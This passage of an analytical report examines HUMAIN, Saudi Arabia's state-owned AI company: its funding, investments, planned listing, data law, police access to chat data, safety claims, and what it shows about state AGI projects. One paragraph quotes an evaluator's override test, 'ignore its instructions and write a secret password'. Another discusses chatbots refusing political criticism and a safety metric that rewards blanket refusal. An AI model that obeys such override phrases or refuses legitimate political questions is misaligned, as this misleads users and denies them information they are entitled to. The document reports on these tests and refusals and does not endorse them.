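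xAI is also supposed to be a customer. It had agreed on a Saudi data centre of at least 500 MW three months before HUMAIN invested. HUMAIN's smaller investments combine the two in a single deal:

- MOZN, which makes software against financial crime, was HUMAIN's first investment in a Saudi company. It will build products on HUMAIN's infrastructure and sell them through HUMAIN's marketplace (Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026)).
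- Arabic.AI, a translation and document company founded in the UAE, took an undisclosed sum and will use HUMAIN's computing and models (Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026)).
- ai.io, a sports technology company in which HUMAIN bought a controlling stake, will also use its infrastructure.

HUMAIN also has a stake in Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generation models. Martin's report on the venture fund gives no amount for the stake.

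The planned venture fund would do this on a much larger scale. HUMAIN outlined a $10 billion fund in 2025. Amin told Martin that it would open in 2026, might be larger, and would have offices in the United States, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia. A separate vehicle, HUMAIN Limitless, would back AI companies inside the kingdom. Amin has not said who will supply the $10 billion, which is almost four times what Aramco is paying in. If HUMAIN uses its own money, it would need a good explanation for investing that much in start-ups while asking outsiders to fund its buildings.

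### How an investor can create its own customers

Part of the explanation is that some of the money would come back, because Amin requires companies the fund backs to use Saudi data centres or hire in the kingdom. For example, if HUMAIN invests $100 million in a start-up that spends $60 million of it renting HUMAIN's chips, HUMAIN can report $60 million in revenue and a busy data centre, even though the revenue came from its own investment.

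This can be good business. If the start-up finds paying customers, it will use their money to renew the contract, and HUMAIN will have a real customer and valuable shares. Microsoft and Amazon both invested in AI developers that ran on their clouds. But if the start-up fails, HUMAIN will have lost $40 million plus the cost of running the chips, and the data centre will lose its customer when the cash runs out. HUMAIN's revenue would look the same in both cases for the first year or two.

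The fund would be large enough to distort HUMAIN's figures. If the companies it backed spent a fifth of $10 billion on HUMAIN's chips over four years, that would be $500 million a year. One megawatt runs about 500 Blackwell chips, and at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour they would bring in

500 × 8,760 × $3 = $13.1 million a year.

So $500 million would rent about 38 MW, slightly more than the planned 2027 capacity of HUMAIN's entire cloud. HUMAIN could fill that cloud using only customers it had paid first.

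At that price, renting 500 MW would cost xAI about $6.6 billion a year, so HUMAIN's $3 billion investment would cover less than six months. A developer of xAI's size doesn't sign up for a data centre just to return an investor's money, although the investment may have helped it to choose Riyadh. The worry about recycled investment applies mostly to small companies, because HUMAIN's money could make up most of their budgets.

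Amin told Martin that his "entire capacity is sold before it's deployed". An investor would need to know who the buyers are to judge what those sales are worth. The cloud's first customers included the Ministry of Commerce, which, like HUMAIN, belongs to the Saudi state. Cohere is to get at least 50 MW of dedicated computing, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*, but it has also agreed to build Arabic models with HUMAIN, so money may flow in both directions. The National reported another 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, so outsiders can't check whether HUMAIN or PIF owns part of that company.

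Large cloud companies that buy their own chips and put them in HUMAIN's buildings would be the most convincing evidence of demand, because they would lose a lot of their own money if it weren't there. PIF's strategy, by contrast, gives the fund the job of helping to "anchor demand" in young industries. That is sensible industrial policy, but it means that early sales in such an industry are weak evidence that anyone would buy without PIF.

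### What a listing would change

Amin was hiring people to prepare HUMAIN's listing in Riyadh and New York while other Saudi companies were withdrawing theirs. Hancock reported that several had done so because of the war, including a contractor that had hoped to raise up to $800 million. A listing as late as 2029 would give the market time to recover and HUMAIN time to produce some results.

HUMAIN could stay under state control after its planned listing, even though the listing, the fund and the bankers give some reason to expect state ownership to be only a first stage. If HUMAIN issued new shares that made up 20% of the enlarged company, PIF would have 40.8%, Aramco 39.2% and the public 20%. PIF would lose its own majority, and with it the power to exempt HUMAIN from parts of the Companies Law, but the two state shareholders together could still outvote everyone else by four to one.

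The sale might not raise much either. If HUMAIN was worth $5.3 billion beforehand, selling a 20% stake in new shares would raise $1.3 billion, enough for about 115 MW of data-centre buildings. To raise $10 billion from the same 20%, HUMAIN would have to be worth $40 billion before the sale, more than seven times as much. It could reach that value by 2029 if the data centres open and fill up, but the state and lenders would have to fund the company until then.

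A listing would certainly give outsiders more information about HUMAIN. The company would have to publish audited accounts showing its revenue, profit and debt. Under international accounting standards, it would also have to report any customers that each supplied 10% or more of its revenue, though it wouldn't have to name them. If it listed in New York, shareholders could sue if it misled them.

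The standards leave some gaps where HUMAIN's finances are least clear. They let state-controlled companies give less detail about their dealings with other arms of the same state, as long as they report the significant ones. They also generally don't treat a start-up as a related party if the investor owns less than 20% and has no significant influence over it. HUMAIN could therefore list its shares, follow every rule and still not reveal how much of its revenue came from small companies in its own venture fund. Investors would have to ask for that figure separately.

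The listing also wouldn't give minority shareholders much say. The New York Stock Exchange normally requires a majority of independent directors, but it exempts companies in which one shareholder or group has more than half the votes. Amin said in September that if the crown prince asked him to build faster, he would "absolutely accelerate". Minority shareholders couldn't stop that, but they could complain or sell their shares, and a falling share price would at least make the cost visible.

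G42 may give up much more than HUMAIN, which would remain under Saudi state control after a 20% listing. If the early talks that Hancock mentioned led to an American majority stake in G42, the buyers could appoint the board and replace the managers, and the Emirati state would lose control of its national AI company.

G42's reason for selling would also be different, because it risks losing its licence-free access to American chips in April 2027 unless it becomes a US company. It hasn't been told to live on less state money. If G42 does sell, that will show that a Gulf state can treat ownership of an AI company as temporary, but the pressure will have come from Washington, not from lenders or a tight budget. Kornai's problem could even remain after the sale if the new American owners trusted Abu Dhabi to keep paying for the data centres.

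HUMAIN's owners are under less pressure to choose. They have no A:5 exemption to lose, and PIF can seek outside money without offering anyone control. If PIF keeps control, some investors will pay less for the shares or stay away, as they would with any company whose majority owner may want something other than profit. PIF still has tens of billions of dollars to raise, and by 2029 it may find that it can't raise the money and keep control. G42's deadline comes two years earlier.

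## Political control, rights and safety

Lenders and future shareholders may make HUMAIN explain its spending, but they have little reason to ask which questions its chatbot refuses or who can read its users' conversations. In most countries a regulator or court would ask about both, but HUMAIN's chairman is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister, so an official who wanted to restrain the company would have to restrain him.

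Something similar happened at PIF in early 2020, when the pandemic had sent share prices down and the crown prince wanted the fund to buy particular stocks. The board voted against the purchase because it looked too risky. According to Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia's Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Another Way for MBS to Consolidate His Power* (2024), PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said in an interview that the crown prince then "took the matter to the King", whose decree let him bypass the fund's own rules. Markets recovered within months, so the purchase may well have made money, but the board's objection had been overruled. The crown prince chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, so a safety objection at HUMAIN would also go to him.

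### The rules that apply to HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically about AI, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. HUMAIN has to follow one general data law. The rest is guidance and several drafts, mostly from SDAIA, the agency that first developed ALLaM.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of HUMAIN | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | In force since 2023 | Consent for using personal data, with exceptions | SDAIA |
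| AI Ethics Principles | Guidance | Assess its own systems and appoint staff to monitor them | SDAIA |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Non-binding, July 2026 | Rate each risk by probability and impact | Voluntary |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft, April 2026 | Register systems, label them and accept audits | SDAIA, if adopted |
| Global AI Hub Law | Draft, April 2025 | Host some foreign data under foreign law | Not settled |

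The AI Ethics Principles sort systems by risk and prohibit those with "unacceptable" risk. A company that adopts them must appoint a responsible AI officer and a system assessor, but LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* explains that the company is mainly responsible for checking its own compliance. Registration with SDAIA is optional. Morrison Foerster notes that the principles describe SDAIA as the enforcement authority, but no AI law backs them, so it is unclear what penalty HUMAIN would face for building a prohibited system.

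The draft Responsible AI Policy would go further. It covers both government bodies and companies, so it would apply to HUMAIN whichever way HUMAIN is classified. Developers would have to build in privacy, transparency and safety from the start, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*. In August 2026 SDAIA was still reviewing the responses to its consultation.

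### What the data law lets the state see

The Personal Data Protection Law gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, correct it and have it destroyed. When HUMAIN Chat launched, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* described the app as fully compliant with Saudi data protection rules. Even if it is, those rules may give users little protection from the government.

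Suppose someone in Riyadh asks HUMAIN Chat about a jailed activist and the police want the conversation. MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the investment ministry's English text, shows what happens next:

1. HUMAIN normally needs the user's consent to disclose personal data. Article 15 removes that requirement when a public entity asks for the data for security purposes or in the public interest.
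2. Article 16 forbids some disclosures, such as those that endanger a person's safety. Its limits don't apply to requests from public entities.
3. If the user later asks the police what they hold, Article 9 lets a public entity restrict access for security reasons.

Article 15 permits HUMAIN to hand over the conversation but does not itself require it to. The article does not mention a court order, though the law's regulations set further procedures.

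HUMAIN may itself be a public entity. The definition includes ministries, public authorities and "any affiliated entity", without specifying how close the affiliation must be. If it covers a company that PIF and Aramco own, HUMAIN could process personal data for security purposes without consent, including data about political beliefs, which the law classes as sensitive. An ordinary company can't rely on a legitimate business interest to use sensitive data without consent, but the security exception doesn't exclude sensitive data.

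The penalties are small for a company of HUMAIN's size. The general maximum fine is 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), according to CMS, and SDAIA can double it for a repeat offence. Aramco's cash investment in HUMAIN was almost 2,000 times the general maximum. The head of the authority that enforces the law chooses the members of the committee that decides on violations, according to Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023).

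### Data embassies

HUMAIN hopes to sell computing abroad, and foreign governments may not want Saudi officials to have this kind of access. At Davos in January 2025, the finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, proposed "data embassies" as a solution. These are data centres in Saudi Arabia whose contents stay under another country's law.

The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 to make this possible, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The draft provides for three types of hub. In a private hub, the foreign government would run the whole data centre, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The law had not been enacted as of May 2026, according to CMS's guide, and there has been no sign of approval since.

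If the law passed, HUMAIN could offer a foreign ministry better protection from the Saudi state than it can offer a Saudi citizen. That protection would still be hard to enforce. A court in the customer's country could forbid HUMAIN to open a file, but the servers, the managers and the police would all be in Riyadh. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* also questions how practical the idea is. A customer with very sensitive records would probably want to encrypt them and keep the keys in its own country, which works for storage but is much harder when HUMAIN's chips have to process the data.

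### Evidence from PIF and the Interior Ministry

Most of the documented abuses concern PIF's other companies. Human Rights Watch based its 2024 report on Saudi decrees, company records, interviews and documents from court cases in Canada and the United States. Some of these documents show that in 2017 an adviser to the crown prince ordered al-Rumayyan to transfer 20 companies to PIF. The state had taken them in its "anti-corruption" campaign, and Human Rights Watch thought it might have done so without due process. One of the companies was the airline whose planes carried Jamal Khashoggi's killers to Istanbul. The documents are strong evidence that PIF took over the airline, but owning the planes doesn't show that the fund's managers knew what the flights were for.

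Human Rights Watch also found that the authorities evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe to clear land for NEOM, arrested people who protested and killed one resident. Courts sentenced two people who had resisted to 50 years in prison and three to death. HUMAIN did not exist at the time and Human Rights Watch doesn't connect it to the evictions, but the company is now building its Oxagon data centre inside the NEOM development. A company with a human rights policy would normally look into how the land became available, but it is unclear whether HUMAIN did.

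PIF, Aramco and NEOM had not replied to Human Rights Watch by the time it published its report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. HUMAIN doesn't seem to have answered rights groups' later warnings about it. In one of the more recent warnings, the Human Rights Foundation wrote in *AI for Individual Rights newsletter 15* that partnerships such as the one with Mistral may give authoritarian governments more influence over how companies in democracies develop AI.

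HUMAIN's clearest link to the security services is a partnership with the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. In 2025 the ministry gave its employees a customised version of HUMAIN Chat to find information and do administrative work. The partnership also covers high-performance computing, data analysis and "decision support", according to Zawya's *Ministry of Interior and HUMAIN launch strategic partnership at Absher Conference*. Prince Bandar bin Abdullah, an assistant minister, said the aim was to modernise the ministry's technology and make it more efficient. Tareq Amin said the partnership would follow "established technical and governance standards".

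An office chatbot is very different from a surveillance system, and no public evidence shows that the ministry uses HUMAIN's products to monitor people. But data analysis and decision support could include planning staff rotas or identifying suspects, and neither the ministry nor HUMAIN has said which uses are intended. The system is subject to the ministry's own cybersecurity and data rules, so the ministry sets the standards for its own use.

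The state's treatment of speech increases the possible harm. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor whom the authorities arrested in 2022 for supporting women's rights on social media and posting photos of herself without an abaya. People also tell chatbots things they would not post. There is no evidence that HUMAIN has given users' conversations to the police, but users have no way to check.

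### Does HUMAIN Chat censor politics?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether ALLaM or HUMAIN Chat refuses political criticism. After the app's launch, Bloomberg suggested that the app might restrict information in line with government policy, according to Tech.az's *Saudi Arabia's AI company unveils halal chatbot*. This was a reasonable suspicion about a state-owned chatbot, but not a finding. Amin said at the time that HUMAIN was proving that competitive technology could take root in "our language, our infrastructures and our values", L'Orient Today reported. The word "values" could have referred to religion, politics or both.

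Nacar included a safety category in his evaluation of HUMAIN Chat, but it mostly covered attempts to trick the model. For example, when he told the model to ignore its instructions and write a secret password, it declined every time. He reported no results on political criticism. His method would also have been a poor way to find censorship because it gave credit for refusing, so a chatbot that declined every question about the crown prince might have scored well on safety.

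Refusals by HUMAIN Chat to criticise Saudi leaders would not by themselves show that its owner was responsible, because American models behave similarly. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, put seven questions about political criticism to ten commercial models, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The models, including Anthropic's Claude, were more likely to refuse to criticise leaders in restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026). It is unclear whether the board tested any of HUMAIN's models.

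A useful test would compare humain-m3 with its base model, MiniMax-M3, and an American model. A researcher could ask all three, in Arabic and English, to criticise the crown prince and several other leaders. If humain-m3 refused only on Saudi subjects, and much more often than MiniMax-M3, the cause would probably be later training or filters that HUMAIN had added. If both models refused equally often, humain-m3 might have inherited the behaviour from MiniMax-M3, which was developed in Shanghai.

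### What HUMAIN has said about safety

HUMAIN promised to put humain-m3 through "safety alignment and fine-tuning" before releasing the weights, Middle East AI News reported in September 2026. That usually means training a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Reports of the launch do not say which dangers HUMAIN would test for, what result would delay the release or whether MiniMax would do the work.

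HUMAIN offered the model to businesses as a research preview before this work was complete. There is a case for offering a hosted preview before releasing weights, because the company can monitor requests, block some of them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But the preview's customers were relying on a model that HUMAIN itself thought needed more safety training.

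It is unclear whether HUMAIN has published safety results for humain-m3 or ALLaM 34B. Nacar's paper cites no safety report from the company. HUMAIN would deserve credit if it has held back the humain-m3 weights because it found a problem, but without published results, outsiders can't tell this from an ordinary delay.

### Can an owner impose safety more easily than a regulator?

Unlike a regulator, an owner doesn't need a rule before it acts. If tests showed that humain-m3 gave useful help with cyberattacks, the crown prince could tell Amin to fix it. He could also order measures that are hard to write into a rule, such as moving the best engineers to safety work for three months, and PIF could accept the lost revenue.

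This is a real but limited advantage, because governments can also stop models they don't own. The US government held no controlling stake in Anthropic when it had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended in June 2026, and the model was off the same day. Ownership matters more for the everyday decisions about staff, money and time that determine how carefully a company tests its models.

Safety also depends on HUMAIN's owner wanting it, and on someone noticing if the owner doesn't. SDAIA is badly placed to notice. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), one SDAIA agency writes data rules, another runs national data infrastructure and a third develops AI. That third agency is the National Center for AI, whose researchers made ALLaM. SDAIA also follows a national strategy that aims to put Saudi Arabia among the top 15 AI countries and attract about $20 billion of investment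 by 2030. An official who delayed HUMAIN's main model for safety reasons would make those targets harder to reach.

Other regulators have become HUMAIN's partners. On 31 August 2026 the Insurance Authority (2026) signed an agreement with the company to support the use of AI and data centres across the insurance industry. If an insurer used a HUMAIN system to reject claims unfairly, the authority would have to investigate a product from a company it had helped to promote.

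Fines work badly too. If the state owns a share s of a company and collects a fine F from it, the state pays sF as an owner and receives F as the government. The real cost falls on the other owners, who pay

(1 − s) × F.

The state owns about 98.8% of HUMAIN, so a 5 million riyal fine would take

(1 − 0.988) × 5,000,000 = 60,000 riyals,

or $16,000, from Aramco's private investors, and the rest would move between state accounts. A fine could still embarrass managers or cost them their bonuses. It would give the owner almost no financial reason to prevent the next violation.

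The US government has power over HUMAIN because the Commerce Department can refuse its next chip licence, which is a far bigger threat than anything in SDAIA's rules. Before Washington approved HUMAIN's first chips, Amin gave American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). But the department's published concerns are about security and who gets to use the chips, so HUMAIN could satisfy Washington completely and still help the police read its users' messages.

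### State ownership and absolute monarchy

Some of these problems would arise at a state-owned AI company in a democracy, and others at a private AI company in Saudi Arabia.

| Problem | State-owned company in a democracy | Private company in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Fines mostly return to the owner | Yes | No |
| The regulator wants the company to succeed | Likely | Possible, if it is a national favourite |
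| Security bodies can obtain users' data without consent | Often, but courts can review it | Yes |
| The head of government can give the managers orders | Sometimes, within the law | Informally |
| Journalists and researchers risk prison for exposing abuses | Rarely | Yes |

Article 15 of the data law lets any company, state-owned or private, disclose data to the security services. Private ownership also did little to protect the 20 companies that PIF received in 2017. For a user worried about the police, the monarchy therefore probably matters more than HUMAIN's shareholders, although state ownership makes it easier for the government to get what it wants without a formal request.

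State ownership does more to explain the weak fines and the friendly regulators. A democracy that owned an AI company would face both problems too, and could reduce them by giving the regulator its own statute and letting users sue. Saudi Arabia can also do some of this. Aramco is almost entirely state-owned, yet it publishes its directors' pay and follows the securities regulator's rules because it has outside investors. The kingdom could similarly write an AI law that requires outside auditors to publish their findings.

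Such a law would probably work best against ordinary failures, such as a data leak or a badly tested model, where the crown prince has no reason to protect those responsible. It would be much weaker against an abuse he had ordered. He also chairs the cabinet, and in August 2026 he presided over the session that approved the statute of a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI ethics in Riyadh, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research and Ethics* (2026) reported. Only the king, his father, could remove him, whereas voters in a democracy could remove a prime minister who misused a state AI company.

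## What one state-owned company can show about other countries

To argue from HUMAIN to full state ownership as the end state for AI, one has to accept four steps:

1. HUMAIN is an example of the arrangement that forecasters expect.
2. Governments whose leading AI companies are private could reach the same arrangement by taking them over.
3. Saudi Arabia owns its AI company for reasons that apply in other countries.
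4. State ownership would last after AI became very powerful.

The problems start with the first step, because the best-known forecast covers who directs the development of AI but not who would own the shares.

### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that models would improve until officials saw them as a decisive military technology. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into the leading labs, would remove any remaining doubt. Congress would then provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the labs would agree more or less voluntarily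 to merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Security was a large part of his argument, because he thought no start-up could keep out a major state's spies. He also thought that a chief executive shouldn't have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that in a crisis someone would have to make safety decisions faster than a regulator could.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", and he compared the government's likely relationship with the labs to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are private companies. He also expected companies to go back to developing civilian products once the most dangerous period was over. So he could turn out to be right without the government ever owning a leading AI company, and even state direction of civilian AI might be temporary.

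*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one legal route. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used it to claim most of the advanced chips could leave private developers, whoever owned them, unable to train frontier models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case more strongly, saying that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also notes that a commission advising Congress on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

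Critics have doubted that a single project is likely or necessary. *Soft Nationalization* points out that private investors have put more than $1 trillion into the frontier AI industry and that tens of thousands of people work in it, which makes it very unlike nuclear research in the 1940s. The paper predicts that the government will gain influence gradually, through separate policies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, steel and computing. Armies depend on all three, yet governments mostly buy them from private producers. The comparison is weaker if AI, unlike electricity, gives whoever gets it first a decisive lead.

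In June 2026 the Cairo Review judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" and that government control of AI labs would probably grow in stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then set conditions on their release, and then have the labs do classified work and prioritize it. It would take over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

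Events so far fit this account better than they fit a single project, though up to two years remain in Aschenbrenner's timeline. The US government did not need to own Anthropic to bring about an 18-day suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 that June. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

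The Saudi state owns nearly all of HUMAIN but can't give itself permission to import the chips, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's position. HUMAIN is therefore an example of a state owning an AI company without having much power over frontier AI. Aschenbrenner predicted that the state would have that power whether or not it owned the companies.

### Founding a company and taking one over

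Saudi Arabia had no private owners to compensate when it founded HUMAIN, but the United States would have many if it took stakes in existing AI companies. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Buying all of it at that price would cost almost as much as PIF's total assets are worth. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake, which would cost about $425 billion if the government paid the market price. President Trump was also considering public stakes, but Stan reported that no legal mechanism existed for acquiring them.

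The US government buys shares in companies it considers strategic. By April 2026 it was the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). But a listed company's largest shareholder can own much less than half of it, and neither Intel nor MP Materials is an AI lab.

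An American takeover would also end up in court. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that the law was ambiguous and that whether the government could use it this way depended on exactly what it demanded. The administration then dropped the threat and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that this went beyond what Congress had authorised.

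Anthropic sued the Department of War and seventeen other federal departments and agencies over the terms of a contract, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A government takeover of the whole company would raise further questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property. PIF, by contrast, founded HUMAIN without having to face a court or a parliament.

The hardest thing to take over may be the staff. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to imagine how a takeover could go wrong:

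1. The government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. The lab complies, but takes twice as long as usual because people have stopped working late and started protecting themselves with paperwork.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Their knowledge of how the systems work goes with them, and the lab has to reorganise.
3. Investors see a political risk and value the company lower, so it can't easily raise money for the chips it has promised to buy.
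4. The government guarantees those commitments. In return it demands board seats, more reporting and classified work, which slow the lab further.
5. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

In this scenario the lab's development slows to "the speed of Lockheed Martin", which Aschenbrenner used as a model for how the arrangement could work.

This is a thought experiment, and no government has taken over a frontier lab. American wartime takeovers of enemy-owned subsidiaries went better, partly because the government kept the technical managers. But an AI researcher with several job offers and a fortune in shares is harder to keep than a wartime factory manager was. jhallard also explains why his argument may stop applying. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse under pressure, but if AI does most of the research, the government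 may only have to control about 15 executives. On that view, a takeover that would fail now could succeed if the government waited.

HUMAIN inherited people from SCAI and other state bodies. Most of them already worked for the state, so the change of employer gave them little new reason to leave. HUMAIN also had no technical lead to lose. In early 2026, by jhallard's estimate, American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a takeover that delayed an American lab by seven months would have erased its lead. After a delay of the same length, HUMAIN can download a better base model.

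A government that founds a company avoids the drawbacks of a takeover, but it then owns a company that can't yet do much. Money doesn't quickly fix this. Meta offered researchers from rival labs packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard judged that it still hadn't caught up. Saudi Arabia's experience is therefore useful to a government with no leading lab, but it provides very little evidence about how a takeover would go in a country that has one.

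Schneier on Security proposes a government takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic only after they have failed on the financial markets, when compensation would be lower. But the best staff might already have left. The labs' finances are fragile because their expensive models lose most of their value within months, and the government would inherit that problem. It would have to keep paying for new models, or its labs would soon fall behind.

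### What else could explain the Saudi case

At least four features of Saudi Arabia could explain why HUMAIN exists and what it has become, even if AI itself does not push governments to own AI companies.

The first is oil wealth. Brazil committed $4.2 billion to AI, including $200 million for a national language model, according to Bondarenko and colleagues. At Tareq Amin's prices, HUMAIN's planned data centre buildings alone would cost about eight times Brazil's whole commitment. Few governments could afford that, even if they wanted to own an AI company. But governments don't have to spend oil money on founding companies, and Kuwait's fund still invests mostly abroad.

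Absolute monarchy also helps, because the crown prince can launch a company, chair it and merge other state bodies into it without asking a legislature. China's leaders have similar freedom but have left the country's leading AI developers in private hands. The Cairo Review attributes this to the range of other tools they have, including model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make a lab valuable. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to seize a developer only if the company became both indispensable and unmanageable.

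The comparison with China suggests that late entry may matter more than the form of government. China could steer strong private developers, but Saudi Arabia had none on that scale when it launched HUMAIN in 2025, so it had to create a company or rely on foreign ones. Open-weight models made a late start easier. The number of government-backed projects that train an open-weight model locally more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, according to a count by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that Wallstreetcn reports.

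A country's dependence on foreign chips could encourage either state or foreign ownership of its AI company. State ownership may help when governments negotiate over chip licences, but the same dependence is pushing G42, in the UAE, towards American owners. Like Saudi Arabia, the UAE is an oil-rich monarchy that needs American chips, so these three features together don't determine who will own a national AI company.

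With only one company to study, nobody can tell how much each feature contributed. Other governments have made different choices. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the state paid for national language models in Brazil, Sweden and Singapore, that companies paid in several other countries, and that mixed public and private funding was common. A government that wants a model in its own language can fund a university or a private developer instead of owning a company that also runs data centres.

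### What the forecast would lead one to expect

Aschenbrenner wrote about the United States on the verge of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), so applying his forecast to Saudi Arabia in 2026 is a stretch. But if the nature of AI itself leads states towards a guarded national project, a company that the state has owned from the start should show some signs of this.

| Expected of a state-owned developer | What HUMAIN does | Match |
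|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Plans to publish humain-m3's weights, according to Middle East AI News | No |
| Security control | Has the crown prince as chairman, but belongs to PIF's industrial portfolio | Partly |
| One national project | Absorbed SCAI and is receiving Aramco's AI assets, Abdel Azim reported | Mostly |
| State funding | Gets $2.6 billion from Aramco and loans of up to $667 million from Infra, reported by Arab News | Yes, so far |
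| Frontier ability | Had MiniMax develop its largest known model, by HUMAIN's own account | No |

State funding and a single national company are weak evidence for the forecast because ordinary industrial policy produces both. For example, PIF has also founded an airline, which is not evidence of a race to superintelligence.

The mismatches are weak evidence against it, because they probably share a cause in HUMAIN's lack of frontier ability. HUMAIN built its main model on weights that anyone can download, so a foreign spy would gain little by stealing it. A company in that position has few secrets to guard, and security officials have less reason to take charge of it.

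Anthropic, a private company, has behaved more like the project Aschenbrenner described. By June 2026 it had given its Mythos model only to selected organisations. According to the Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. This suggests that secrecy and security control depend more on how capable a model is than on who owns its developer. A comparison of two companies in very different countries can't prove that, but it would explain why full state ownership has not made HUMAIN secretive about its models.

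### What one case can establish

HUMAIN shows that a state can own an AI company without controlling its inputs. Its chips require licenses from the US government, and a company in Shanghai developed its largest known model. One example is enough to show that this is possible, whether or not Saudi Arabia is typical. It is also a useful warning to governments that hope owning an AI company will make them independent.

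HUMAIN says almost nothing about how common full state ownership will become. By the middle of 2026, 67 countries had launched 184 government-backed AI projects, 41 of them that year, according to the CNAS count in Wallstreetcn. Suppose each of those countries independently has a probability p of ending up with a fully state-owned national AI company. The chance of finding at least one such company is

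1 − (1 − p)⁶⁷.

If p is 5%, the chance is about 97%. If p is 50%, it is almost 100%. Someone who looks for a state-owned AI company will very probably find one in either case, so finding HUMAIN barely helps to show whether such companies are rare or common. A country picked at random would be much better evidence, because finding full state ownership there would be ten times as likely if p were 50% as if it were 5%. Countries also copy one another, so their choices aren't independent, but that doesn't justify generalizing from a case that people study because it is unusual.

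HUMAIN offers just as little evidence about how long state ownership lasts. It has been state-owned for less than 19 months and already plans to sell shares by 2029. More importantly, an end state is an arrangement for a world with very powerful AI, and HUMAIN has never developed a model powerful enough to test one. A government might be less willing to give up a company whose models could decide a war, or a rival power might force it to.

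### Observations that would change this

A frontier model that HUMAIN trained alone would be the most informative development, because it would show that a state can found a company and reach the frontier without taking over a private lab. For the model to count, HUMAIN's researchers would have to choose the data and run the pre-training themselves, and the model would have to do well on tests that its developers hadn't seen. The 3-trillion-parameter model that Amin promised for December 2026 wouldn't count if HUMAIN only hosts it. If HUMAIN trained such a model and then kept the weights under guard, that would also support Aschenbrenner's view that powerful AI brings in the security services.

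A sale of PIF's majority would be evidence that state ownership is temporary, but only if the shares went to private investors rather than Aramco. If PIF sold because it needed money, other governments with tight budgets might do the same. If it sold to keep access to American chips, the sale would be better evidence about countries that depend on Washington than about state ownership in general.

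Evidence from countries unlike Saudi Arabia would help most in judging how common state ownership will be. For example, a democracy without oil wealth could found a company like HUMAIN, or the US government, which holds minority stakes in companies such as Intel, could take a majority stake in a frontier lab. If it did, counting the senior researchers still at the lab a year later would directly test jhallard's argument.

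Researchers could already improve on a single case by recording, for each of the 184 projects in the CNAS count, who owns the developer, whether the state founded it or took it over, and whether it trains its own models. Repeating this every year would show how often governments choose full ownership and how often they later give it up.
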